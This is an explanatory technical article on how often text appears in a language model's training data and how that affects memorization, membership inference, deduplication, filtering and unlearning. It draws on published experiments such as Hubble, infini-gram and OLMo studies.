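# How often something appears in training data, and what that means for memorization, filtering and unlearning in language models

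## How a language model learns from text it meets once or many times

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text, the training corpus. Some things appear in the corpus only once, such as a remark on a forum or the opening hours of a village museum. Others, such as the capital of France or the wording of a common software licence, appear many thousands or even millions of times. How often something appears affects whether the finished model can repeat or use it, and how hard it is to keep it out of the model or remove it later.

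An *exposure* is one occasion when a model trains on a text containing a given fact, passage or behaviour. The *repetition count* is the total number of exposures during training.

### Prediction, loss and one step of training

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous" (Chang and Bergen, *Language Model Behavior*, 2023). The list of possible tokens is fixed. It has 250,624 entries in most of the K2-Horizon models, six openly documented models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token on its list, and the probabilities sum to one.

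The measure of success is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The *loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model gave a 50 percent probability adds 0.69 to the sum, one it gave 2 percent adds 3.91, and one it gave 100 percent adds nothing. A low loss means that the model gave most of the tokens in the text a high probability.

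To lower the loss, the training program computes its gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. This is one gradient step. It has no separate penalty for wrong tokens, but *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the other tokens together lose whatever probability the right token gains, because the probabilities have to sum to one.

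At each step, the program averages the gradient over a large batch of text, so no update depends on a single sentence alone. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) used about 25 million tokens per step to train Soofi S, the model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. A sentence of a dozen tokens makes up about one two-millionth of such a batch.

### One sentence, met once and then again

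Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The Tarn Hollow bridge closes to lorries at dusk." The bridge is an invention, so until the model has trained on this sentence it can only go by similar ones. After "closes to lorries at" it might give "night" 30 percent and "dusk" 2 percent. (These numbers are made up, and the changes are larger than real ones so that they show.)

When the sentence comes up in a batch, the training step raises "dusk" from 2 to 4 percent, and the loss on that token drops from 3.91 to 3.22. Training then moves on to billions of tokens about other things. A few of those texts have roads that close "at night", which pushes "dusk" down directly. Most have nothing to do with bridges, but they change the same parameters and gradually wear away much of the earlier adjustment. By the time the sentence comes round again, "dusk" is at 2.5 percent, still above the original 2.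 The second exposure doubles it to 5 percent, and it falls to 3 percent after another long stretch of other text. If this cycle repeats enough times, "dusk" overtakes "night", and the model will complete the sentence as the corpus did.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, recorded this pattern of rise, fade and build-up in OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They inserted passages about invented people and places into its training and checked the probabilities after every step. The rise took several steps because the usual training methods carry some of each adjustment over into later steps. They hypothesize that if the exposures are too far apart, each gain may wear off completely before the next one arrives, and then no amount of further training at that rate will teach the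 fact.

In practice, one exposure has very little effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of the main training of a small model, OLMo 2 1B, and inserted thousands of documents once each. For every inserted document, they had a similar one that they had left out by coin flip. At the end of the run, a single exposure had made a document's tokens on average about 2 percent more probable in relative terms, which would raise the probability of "dusk" from 2 percent to 2.04 percent. The effect varied so much between documents that the spread was larger than the average.

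### The phases of training

Most exposures happen in *pretraining*, the long first phase of next-token prediction on general text. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were trained on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, much of it synthetic, meaning written by other models.

An *epoch* is one full pass through a set of data. Developers seldom give every source the same number of epochs, so working out how often a model trains on a text requires knowing both the number of copies in each source and the number of epochs for that source. For the first phase of training Soofi S, Droste and colleagues planned 8.4 epochs of one pool of high-quality German web pages and none of the medium-quality English pages. A page that occurs once in the German pool therefore gets about eight exposures, and a page with three copies gets about 25.

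Some developers call the phase towards the end of pretraining *annealing*, and others call it mid-training. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a shift in this phase from bulk web text to a smaller, selected mixture with more code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate falls to near zero. In Soofi S, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak over about 5 trillion tokens. An exposure in this phase changes the model less than an early one, but less training follows to undo that change.

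*Post-training* then turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It includes more next-token prediction, now on demonstrations of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Post-training is short compared with pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations afterwards. But a model can be exposed to examples of how to behave long before post-training. The K2-Horizon developers put records of a model using tools into mid-training, and Droste and colleagues included instruction-style text in the mixture from the first phase on.

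### Four things that "the model has learned it" can mean

People who disagree about whether a model has learned something often have different tests in mind. At least four are in use, and the bridge sentence can be used in all of them. Each test needs a comparison model that is as similar as possible but was never trained on the sentence.

| Sense of "learned" | Test | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
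| Lower loss on the text | Compute the loss on the whole sentence | The loss is lower than in the comparison model |
| Verbatim memorization | Supply "The Tarn Hollow bridge closes to" and let the model continue | It writes "lorries at dusk", word for word |
| Factual recall | Ask until what time of day a truck can cross at Tarn Hollow | It answers dusk, or nightfall, and the comparison model does not |
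| Disposition | Ask for many delivery plans by lorry, at 11 p.m., to a village across the river, without mentioning the closure | More of the plans take another road than in the comparison model |

The loss test is the most sensitive. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages into the training data of several models a known number of times and found that the loss test detected them at fewer copies than a word-for-word test did. The loss test needs a comparison model because a sentence full of stock phrases has a low loss in any model. The word-for-word test also needs one for a text as short as this, since a model could well guess "at dusk" without having seen the text.

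*Verbatim memorization* is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word from its beginning. *Factual recall* is the ability to give a fact in answer to a question worded differently from the training text. A model can have the first without the second. Later training can also weaken a model's recall of a fact more than its memory of the sentence that stated it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model twenty invented facts one after another. The model came to answer every question about some of the earlier facts incorrectly, yet the sentences that stated those facts mostly remained more probable (had lower loss) than before it had trained on them.

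A *disposition* is harder to test for. O'Neill and colleagues come close with questions that require the model to act on a fact. For example, they invented a metal that melts when it gets cold, and they ask how to make a solid piece of it liquid. But such a question still points to the fact. A disposition shows up when the request doesn't point to it, and it is measured as a rate over many requests rather than by one right answer. A model can also learn a disposition from text that never states it. Thousands of dispatch records in which somebody checks for closures before choosing a route could teach a model to check for closures, even if none of them mentions Tarn Hollow. For a habit such as flattering the user, there is no obvious passage to count. A repetition count is therefore harder to define for a disposition than for the other three senses.

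### The long tail of web text

Some text appears on the web far more often than other text. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed near-identical documents from a corpus, split the remaining text at line breaks and counted how often each line occurred. Lines that occurred only once made up 54 percent of the text by length, while lines that occurred more than 20 times still made up 11 percent. These frequent lines were mostly page templates, menus, copyright notices and advertisements. Lines that occurred two to four times were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and passages that one site had copied from another.

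Whole pages have the same kind of distribution. *Near-duplicates* are texts that differ in a few words, but a model learns much the same thing from each. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that most groups of near-duplicates in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, were pairs, while one group had 250,933 members.

Researchers call this shape, with a few items at enormous counts and a great many at one or two, a *long tail*. Facts and strings of text both follow it, but their counts do not match. A model may train on a million identical copies of a licence notice and learn almost nothing after the first hundred. The closure of a village bridge may be mentioned three times, each in different words. A search for copied text would miss these mentions, so counting them requires other methods.

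A count also has to be compared with the size of the corpus. An item's *share* is its exposures or tokens divided by the corpus total. If the twelve-token bridge sentence appears 100 times in a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, its share is about one in 18 billion. Training on the rest of the corpus can gradually reduce what the model gained from those exposures.

### Two ways to keep knowledge out of a model

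Developers may not want a model to know some things, for instance because they are private or would help someone build a weapon. Developers can address this before or after training.

*Filtering* means finding unwanted material in the corpus and removing it before the model trains on it. No filter finds everything. *Filter recall* is the fraction of the unwanted material that the filter finds, and the *residual count* is the number of exposures that remain. If a filter catches 99 percent of the exposures to each of two hazardous facts, one with 10,000 exposures and one with 50, the first fact has a residual count of 100. The second has a residual count of 0.5 on average, so often no exposures remain. Whether 100 is too many depends on the *learning threshold*, the count or share below which a model shows little or no trace of having learned something. With a threshold of 30 exposures, the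 filter fails on the first fact and succeeds on the second despite having the same recall for both, so a developer can't judge whether a filter is good enough from its recall alone.

*Unlearning* changes an already trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the *forget set*. The *retain set* is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. The natural standard of comparison is a model trained from the start without the forget set, but retraining a large model for every request is too expensive.

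Repetition should affect unlearning too, judging from how training works, but only experiments can confirm this. If the bridge closure appears in one sentence, the model retains only a faint trace of it, and there may be little to remove. If it appears in ten thousand timetables, complaints and route descriptions, gradient steps have reinforced it in many wordings, and a forget set with twenty of those texts omits nearly all the text the model learned it from. Stronger unlearning might also damage what the model has learned about other bridges, which belongs to the retain set.

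Whether a model has learned something also depends on what "learned" means. A model that no longer answers "dusk" may still have a lower loss on the original sentence than a model that never trained on it. This is a reason to check unlearning with a *relearning test*, which trains the model a little further and measures how quickly the missing knowledge comes back.

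## Counting how often something appears in a training corpus

A repetition count depends on what counts as a repetition. If the original sentence says that lorries can't cross the Tarn Hollow bridge after dark, an exact search finds only copies of that sentence, while a looser search also finds near-duplicates that say "trucks" instead of "lorries". A count of the fact includes every passage from which a reader would learn it, and a count of the disposition to check for closures includes texts in which somebody does so on any road. These counts can differ a hundredfold. Copies and near-duplicates matter most for verbatim memorization, and statements of the fact matter most for factual recall.

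The work then goes in this order:

1. Choose the unit: exact string, near-duplicate, fact in any wording, or class of behaviour.
2. Search each source in the corpus for matches.
3. Multiply each source's matches by the number of epochs for that source.
4. Read a random sample of the matches and correct the count.

### Exact strings

The usual tool for exact strings is infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) describe in *Infini-gram*. It relies on a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the corpus. Suppose the whole corpus is "the bridge closes and the bridge opens". Reading from each word to the end gives seven suffixes, which the program sorts alphabetically:

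| Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 4 | and the bridge opens |
| 2 | bridge closes and the bridge opens |
| 6 | bridge opens |
| 3 | closes and the bridge opens |
| 7 | opens |
| 1 | the bridge closes and the bridge opens |
| 5 | the bridge opens |

The array stores only the left column. Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with "the bridge" next to each other, here in the last two rows. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last matching rows by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and discarding the half that can't contain the row. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The count is the number of rows from the first match to the last.

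Infini-gram stores seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for the position. Its developers indexed RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days on one machine. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is. Counts from separate indexes can be added together, so a developer can index each source separately and weight the sources later.

The count is exact for the string in the query, but a typo, a line break or a different capital letter makes a different string. Tokenizers make this worse, because the same word can become different tokens at the start of a line and after a space. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) avoids the tokenizer problem by indexing raw bytes. It builds its compressed index 18 times faster than the best earlier software for that type of index, using about a third of the memory. Short strings can also match too much.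 A count for "Buffalo" can include mentions of the city, the animal and the football team.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces a model's output back to the training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the corpus, then ranks the documents containing them by keyword overlap. Because it relies on exact matches, small edits can make it miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, few of which contained a renamed variable, but scored 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. On this scale, a tool gets 100 for ranking the true source first and 50 for ranking it second.

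### Facts

The fact that Dante was born in Florence can be worded in many ways, but most of them name both Dante and Florence. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used this to count documents relevant to quiz questions. They ran an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each to a database entry, so that Florence the city and a nurse called Florence get different labels. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. They then ran the linker on each question and its answer, and counted the documents listed for both the question entity and the answer entity. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

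To check the results, they picked 300 questions and read one matching document for each. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. The method therefore overcounts documents that state the fact by about a factor of three. It also misses some occurrences, because the linker doesn't catch every mention and a document that repeats the fact ten times counts once. Even so, these counts tracked model accuracy much better than counts of either entity alone.

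*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labels entities in English Wikipedia more thoroughly. It combines an entity linker with editors' hyperlinks and coreference resolution, which works out, for example, that "the team" in an article means the Buffalo Bills. This method found more correct mentions than string search for 66 to 80 percent of the entities tested, depending on the type of string search. At least 97 percent of the passages it returned mentioned the right entity, as judged by a language model. That share fell to 84 percent for a case-sensitive search for the main name as it returned more passages, and to 27 percent for a case-insensitive search that also tried every alias. Adding aliases did more harm than good because many of them also mean something else.

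The 97 percent can't be compared with the one third that Kandpal and colleagues found, because it measures whether a passage mentions an entity, which is a much easier test than whether a document states a fact. The labelling is also slow, taking five days on eight graphics processors for 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take nearly four years.

Counting how often two names appear within a fixed distance of each other takes less computation. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025), a study of unlearning, used infini-gram to count how often pairs such as a country and its capital occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the training corpus of the OLMo model it studied. The window excludes long documents that mention the two names pages apart. But this method again matches plain strings, so it misses other forms of a name and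 can count other people who share it. The pair "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice" and "William Shakespeare" has a count of only 128, surely because hardly anyone writes out the full title. "Jesus" and "Mary" have a count of 9,009,989, and some of those passages presumably concern Mary Magdalene.

Counts in the millions are probably estimates, too. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation of its public service, a search for two terms together becomes approximate when either term has more than 50,000 matches. The service then examines a random 50,000 of the documents containing that term and estimates the total from them. The sample can miss every co-occurrence, so the search can return zero even for a pair like "birds" and "oil". The default window is 100 tokens, but users can set it as high as 1,000, so a published co-occurrence count is hard to interpret unless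 the window is also reported.

### From matches to exposures

If source $s$ has $m_s$ matches and training runs over it for $e_s$ epochs, an estimate of the repetition count is

$$\text{exposures} \approx \sum_s e_s \, m_s \, \frac{p_s}{r_s}$$

where $p_s$ is the fraction of the matches that are genuine and $r_s$ is the fraction of all genuine passages that the search finds.

Counting appearances in a corpus without accounting for training epochs can hide an effect or create one. The *Pythia* models come in two versions, one trained on a corpus called the Pile and the other on a copy with duplicates removed. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the second version had memorized only slightly less. The paper suggests this may be because the second version trained for 1.5 epochs, so the extra half pass put back some of the repetition that deduplication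 had removed.

Reading a sample of matches gives an estimate of $p_s$. For a sample of 300 documents and an estimate of 33 percent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Estimating $r_s$ is harder because it requires a set of genuine passages found without using the search. One way is to read everything in a small part of the corpus, such as a local newspaper's archive, and check how many of the genuine passages the search returns.

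The obvious way to measure how common a class of behaviour is in a corpus is to draw documents at random, have people or a model label them against a written definition, and calculate the share that show it. This works for common behaviours but gives poor estimates for rare ones. If none of 10,000 random documents shows the behaviour, its share could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95 percent confidence), or 300,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. For a rare behaviour, it makes more sense to search with keywords or a fast classifier first and label the results, although any examples the search misses will not be counted.

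### One capital city, three counts

Krishnan and colleagues give a count of 44,341 for Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad. The other two counts in this table are invented to show how the methods differ.

| Unit | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The string "Oranjestad is the capital of Aruba" | Exact search | 900 (invented) |
| Both names within 200 tokens | Co-occurrence search | 44,341 |
| The fact in any wording | Co-occurrence, corrected by hand | about 6,700 (invented) |

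The third count includes only passages that state or plainly imply that Oranjestad is the capital. Many of the 44,341 passages will instead be hotel addresses, flight timetables and weather reports. Suppose that someone reads 300 of them and finds 36 that qualify, which is 12 percent, or about 5,300 of the full set. Suppose also that the search finds only 80 percent of such statements, because some pages have "the island's capital, Oranjestad" in the text and "Aruba" only in a distant heading. Dividing by 0.8 to correct for this gives about 6,700. Sampling error alone gives a range from 4,600 to 8,700. Training for 1.5 epochs over the whole corpus would raise the estimate to about 10,000 exposures.

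With these numbers, the exact search finds about one statement in seven, and co-occurrence overstates the total more than sixfold. The corrected count excludes text that doesn't state that Oranjestad is the capital but may still help a model guess it, such as a hotel address that ends "Oranjestad, Aruba".

### Deduplication and what survives it

*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the long tail of duplicates in web data follows a power law, with the number of passages that have $k$ copies roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$ for some constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 2, passages with 1,000 copies would be a hundred times rarer than passages with 100. Most developers deduplicate their data before training to reduce this repetition. Some delete the extra copies, while others keep them but sample them less often, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). In the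 second case, a search of the corpus finds more copies than the model will train on.

Exact deduplication commonly follows a rule from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*: use a suffix array to find every run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once, and delete the repeats. Fuzzy deduplication looks for near-duplicates, usually among whole documents. It treats each document as a set of short overlapping runs of text and compares two sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

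$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A corpus has far too many pairs of documents to compare directly, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each run of text in a document into a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with about a hundred hash functions produces a short signature for each document, and comparing two signatures gives a good estimate of the documents' similarity.

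Scattered changes lower this similarity sharply. A 100-token text contains 96 overlapping runs of five tokens. If one token in the middle is changed, the copy and the original share 91 of the 101 distinct runs found in either, a similarity of 0.90. If ten tokens spread through the text are changed, they share only 46 of 146, or 0.32. With a typical threshold of 0.8, deduplication removes the copy with one change and keeps the copy with ten.

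A model still learns a good deal from an altered copy of a passage. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, continued the training of four models of roughly one to three billion parameters on data that included artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them. They measured how well they could tell from each model's probabilities which passages had been in the data, then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A near-duplicate with ten tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect.

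Paraphrases written by other language models contributed between 0.13 and 0.34 times as much to memorization as exact copies, and those that kept more of the original wording contributed more. So memorization of a particular passage depends more on shared words than on shared meaning. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

SlimPajama is a public corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its makers removed near-duplicate documents, which made up half of the original data, but more than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each. Researchers took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and scanned 5 percent of the corpus for near-duplicates. Scaling up to the whole corpus, they estimated that each sequence had, on average, about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits, in addition to its exact copies, and over 20,000 within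 50 edits. Deleting every near-duplicate that shared a 50-token run with the original would still leave about 2,500 per sequence within 20 edits. Some near-duplicates come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which are almost identical apart from the name and a few details.

This makes older studies of memorization harder to interpret, because they mostly counted exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye sampled repeated 100-token sequences from the Pile, which many of those studies used, and found in *Mosaic Memory* (2024) that nearly 30 percent had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed. For 10 percent of the sampled sequences, these near-duplicates outnumbered the exact copies. Near-duplicates may also explain why, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), deduplication reduced memorization by two thirds for passages with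 fewer than 35 copies but didn't help for those with more than about 100. The paper suggests that deduplication missed some of the copies.

### Passages that a model completes without an exact copy

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected 151,598 passages of 50 tokens whose second half it completed word for word when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the passages.

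The researchers then took a random sample of the passages that models still completed and searched the original data for similar text. They found near-duplicates of every one. When they used a much stricter filter, which removed any text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1 percent, mostly predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals. Many of the passages in such tests are not very distinctive. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a version of OLMo, software licences and other boilerplate were common among the memorized texts.

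In a second experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took texts that the models couldn't have trained on, such as a recent social media post about tokenization. They created up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, for example by putting random tokens in half the positions, and trained existing models on these. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce the post word for word. A search of that training data for the original post would have found no copies, although every document in it was made from the post.

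### When the corpus is secret

Many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to count in a different corpus. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in OpenWebText, a much smaller public corpus, and scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's data. They put these results in an appendix because the estimates are uncertain. Outsiders can now also use infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, a public service that counts strings in a 2025 crawl of the web.

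A proxy corpus like this is good for ranking items by frequency. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same quiz questions in the Pile and in ROOTS, a large corpus collected independently, and found a rank correlation of 0.96. Absolute counts are far less certain, especially for rare items. Suppose the proxy is a random fiftieth of the secret corpus. If an item occurs four times in the proxy, its true count could be anywhere from about 55 to 510. If it doesn't occur at all, its true count could be as high as 150. A real proxy also isn't a random sample. The developer may have filtered the same web pages differently, removed more duplicates, or trained on some sources for eight epochs, and outsiders can't correct for any of this.

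A subject's popularity is a weaker substitute. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page predicted a model's accuracy less well than the number of passages that mentioned the subject and answer together. Page views don't measure how often a subject appears with a particular answer. For example, millions of people may look up a footballer whose mother's birthplace appears on the web only once.

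A model's loss on a passage also gives some evidence of how often the passage appeared in training, because the loss falls with repetition. But turning a loss into a count requires calibration, and Shilov and colleagues note that the strength of memorization depends heavily on model size, learning rate and the passage itself. A calibration made on an open model may therefore be badly wrong for a closed one. Even a perfect calibration would give only an equivalent number of exact copies, so it could not distinguish six exact copies from ten near-duplicates.

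## Judging whether a repeated passage can be reproduced word for word

Suppose a developer counts how often a passage appears in a training corpus, allows for epochs and near-duplicates, and arrives at 40 exposures. A model with 1 billion parameters probably can't reproduce the passage word for word, but one with 8 billion may well reproduce much of it. Estimates like these come from experiments in which researchers inserted the copies themselves, whereas earlier studies relied on copies already in the data.

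### The first measurements

In 2022, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models, on passages from the Pile, their training corpus. The researchers cut off the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each passage and gave the model the rest as a prompt. The model continued the passage by *greedy decoding*, always choosing the most probable next token. A passage counted as *extractable* if the model's first 50 tokens matched the ones removed.

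A random sample of the Pile would contain hardly any text with hundreds of copies, so the researchers drew 1,000 passages for each narrow band of counts, from 2 copies up to about 900. The extractable fraction rose log-linearly with the number of copies, going up by about the same number of percentage points each time the count grew by the same factor. Passages with only a few copies were seldom extractable, but some were. The fraction rose similarly with model size, by 19 percentage points for a tenfold increase. Longer prompts also made more passages extractable. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33 percent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 percent after one of 450. The sample had a much higher proportion of repeated text than the Pile does, so these percentages are a poor estimate of how much of the whole corpus the model had memorized.

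Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text without prompts from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and checked how often runs of 100 characters from the training data turned up. A run with 10 copies in the training data turned up about 1,000 times as often as a run with one. If the relation is a power law, the rate grows with roughly the cube of the count. A model that drew text at random from its training data would produce the run with 10 copies only ten times as often.

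The curves differ because a model given a prompt only has to continue the passage, while a model writing freely also has to begin it, which it hardly ever does with rare text. Kandpal and colleagues also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on the web corpus C4 and the other on C4 without its repeated passages. The second produced about 20 times less training text.

### Repeated text is often easy text

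Much of the text with thousands of copies is boilerplate, which a model can partly guess. To measure this, the GPT-Neo researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on other web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, common phrases or the same few tokens repeated.

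So guessing explains only a small part of the total. But easy text may also need fewer exposures, in which case the curve would mix the effects of copies and simplicity. One result from Kandpal and colleagues hints at this. Doubling the number of epochs raised the rate of copying about threefold, while under the cube rule, doubling the number of copies would raise it eightfold. Part of the gap may come from the kind of text that has many copies, and part from the larger share of the corpus that extra copies take up.

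When a model reproduces a passage that has few copies in its training data, the text can often be simple enough to predict from the prompt. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) collected passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters seemed to have memorized, and read the 6 percent with the lowest counts. Of these, 54 percent came from templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Another 21 percent had more copies that the search had missed because their spacing, punctuation or wording differed. A further 17 percent followed a pattern such as ascending numbers, and the remaining 8 percent combined common phrases by a rule that the model could infer from the prompt.

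They then tested a single exposure by putting a new passage into one batch and continuing to train a partly trained Pythia model. With batches of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce about 12 tokens of the passage at its peak, 25 to 100 steps later. The number fell as the batches grew, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. When the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens, the model reproduced only about 5. In longer tests with 20 or 40 exposures, shuffled passages were again harder to memorize in nearly every case. Ordinary, predictable language therefore needs fewer exposures than gibberish, and a curve drawn from naturally repeated text mixes the effect of predictability with the effect of repetition.

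### Letting chance decide the count

The Hubble suite from Wei and colleagues solves this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. Its eight core models come in two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and two corpus sizes, 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Each combination has a standard model and a "perturbed" one whose training data contains planted texts, including passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so a passage with 64 copies is on average no simpler than one with none. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts. The planted copies made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger.

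Hubble also shows that the loss test can detect the effect of repetition at fewer copies than the word-for-word test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss was measurably lower after 4 copies. The word-for-word test, which gave the model 50 tokens and required it to reproduce the next 100, showed a difference only from 16 copies on.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this gap. If the model gives the correct tokens of a passage the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ and picks each token at random according to its probabilities, it reproduces all $T$ tokens with probability

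$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = e^{-T \times \text{loss}}$$

where the loss is the average per token. For 100 tokens at 90 percent each, $P$ is about 1 in 38,000. At 99 percent each it is 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent. The loss falls steadily over this range, while recitation goes from almost never to almost always. Greedy decoding is more forgiving, because the correct token only needs to be the most probable one, but it needs to be so at all 100 positions.

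Tests that ask for a short answer or a choice between options show an effect after far fewer copies than word-for-word reproduction requires. On three of Hubble's question sets, accuracy rose after a single copy of the question and its answer. When Wei and colleagues planted one of two sentences with the same meaning, the models began to prefer the planted wording at 4 copies.

How well the model recalled details from the biographies depended heavily on the prompt. The biographies describe invented people, with details such as birthplace, university, date of birth and email address. When the prompt contained the whole biography up to the missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the right answer nearly every time with just 16 copies in its training data. It did much worse when given only the person's name. For example, it could write out a person's long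 identification code after the full preceding text but not after the name alone. However, it reproduced email addresses well with every kind of prompt.

### Membership inference and its score

*Membership inference* means trying to determine whether a passage was in the training data, even if the model can't recite it. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the passage and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. Researchers test this method on passages they know were in the data (members) and passages they know were not.

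The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member as the likelier member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The simplest method ranks passages by loss, so a score of 0.73 means that the member has the lower loss in 73 out of 100 such pairs, not that 73 percent of verdicts on single passages would be right.

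Wei and colleagues report these scores for the loss method on the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Model and text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion, biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion, test questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
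| 1 billion, little-read books | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion, biographies | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion, test questions | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which never trained on any of these texts, should score 0.5 everywhere. It scored between 0.46 and 0.55, so the single-copy scores in the table are within the noise. This fits Banaei and colleagues' finding that one exposure has a tiny effect on average. The best other method in the comparison scored 0.58 at one copy.

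A few passages can be exposed even when the AUC is near 0.5. When Kandpal and colleagues ran membership inference on text that their models had written, the AUC for single-copy text was close to chance. But with a cut-off that wrongly flagged only one non-member in 1,000, the best method identified 10 percent of single-copy members and as many as 60 percent of members with many copies. The 10 percent doesn't apply to the corpus as a whole, because text that a model produces on its own isn't a random sample of it.

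### Larger models need fewer copies

Eight times as many parameters have roughly the same effect on the Hubble scores as four times as many copies. The smaller model at 64 copies scores about as well as the larger one at 16. Both score 0.73 on books, and on biographies the smaller model scores 0.93 and the larger 0.90. On test questions, the smaller model still scores somewhat lower.

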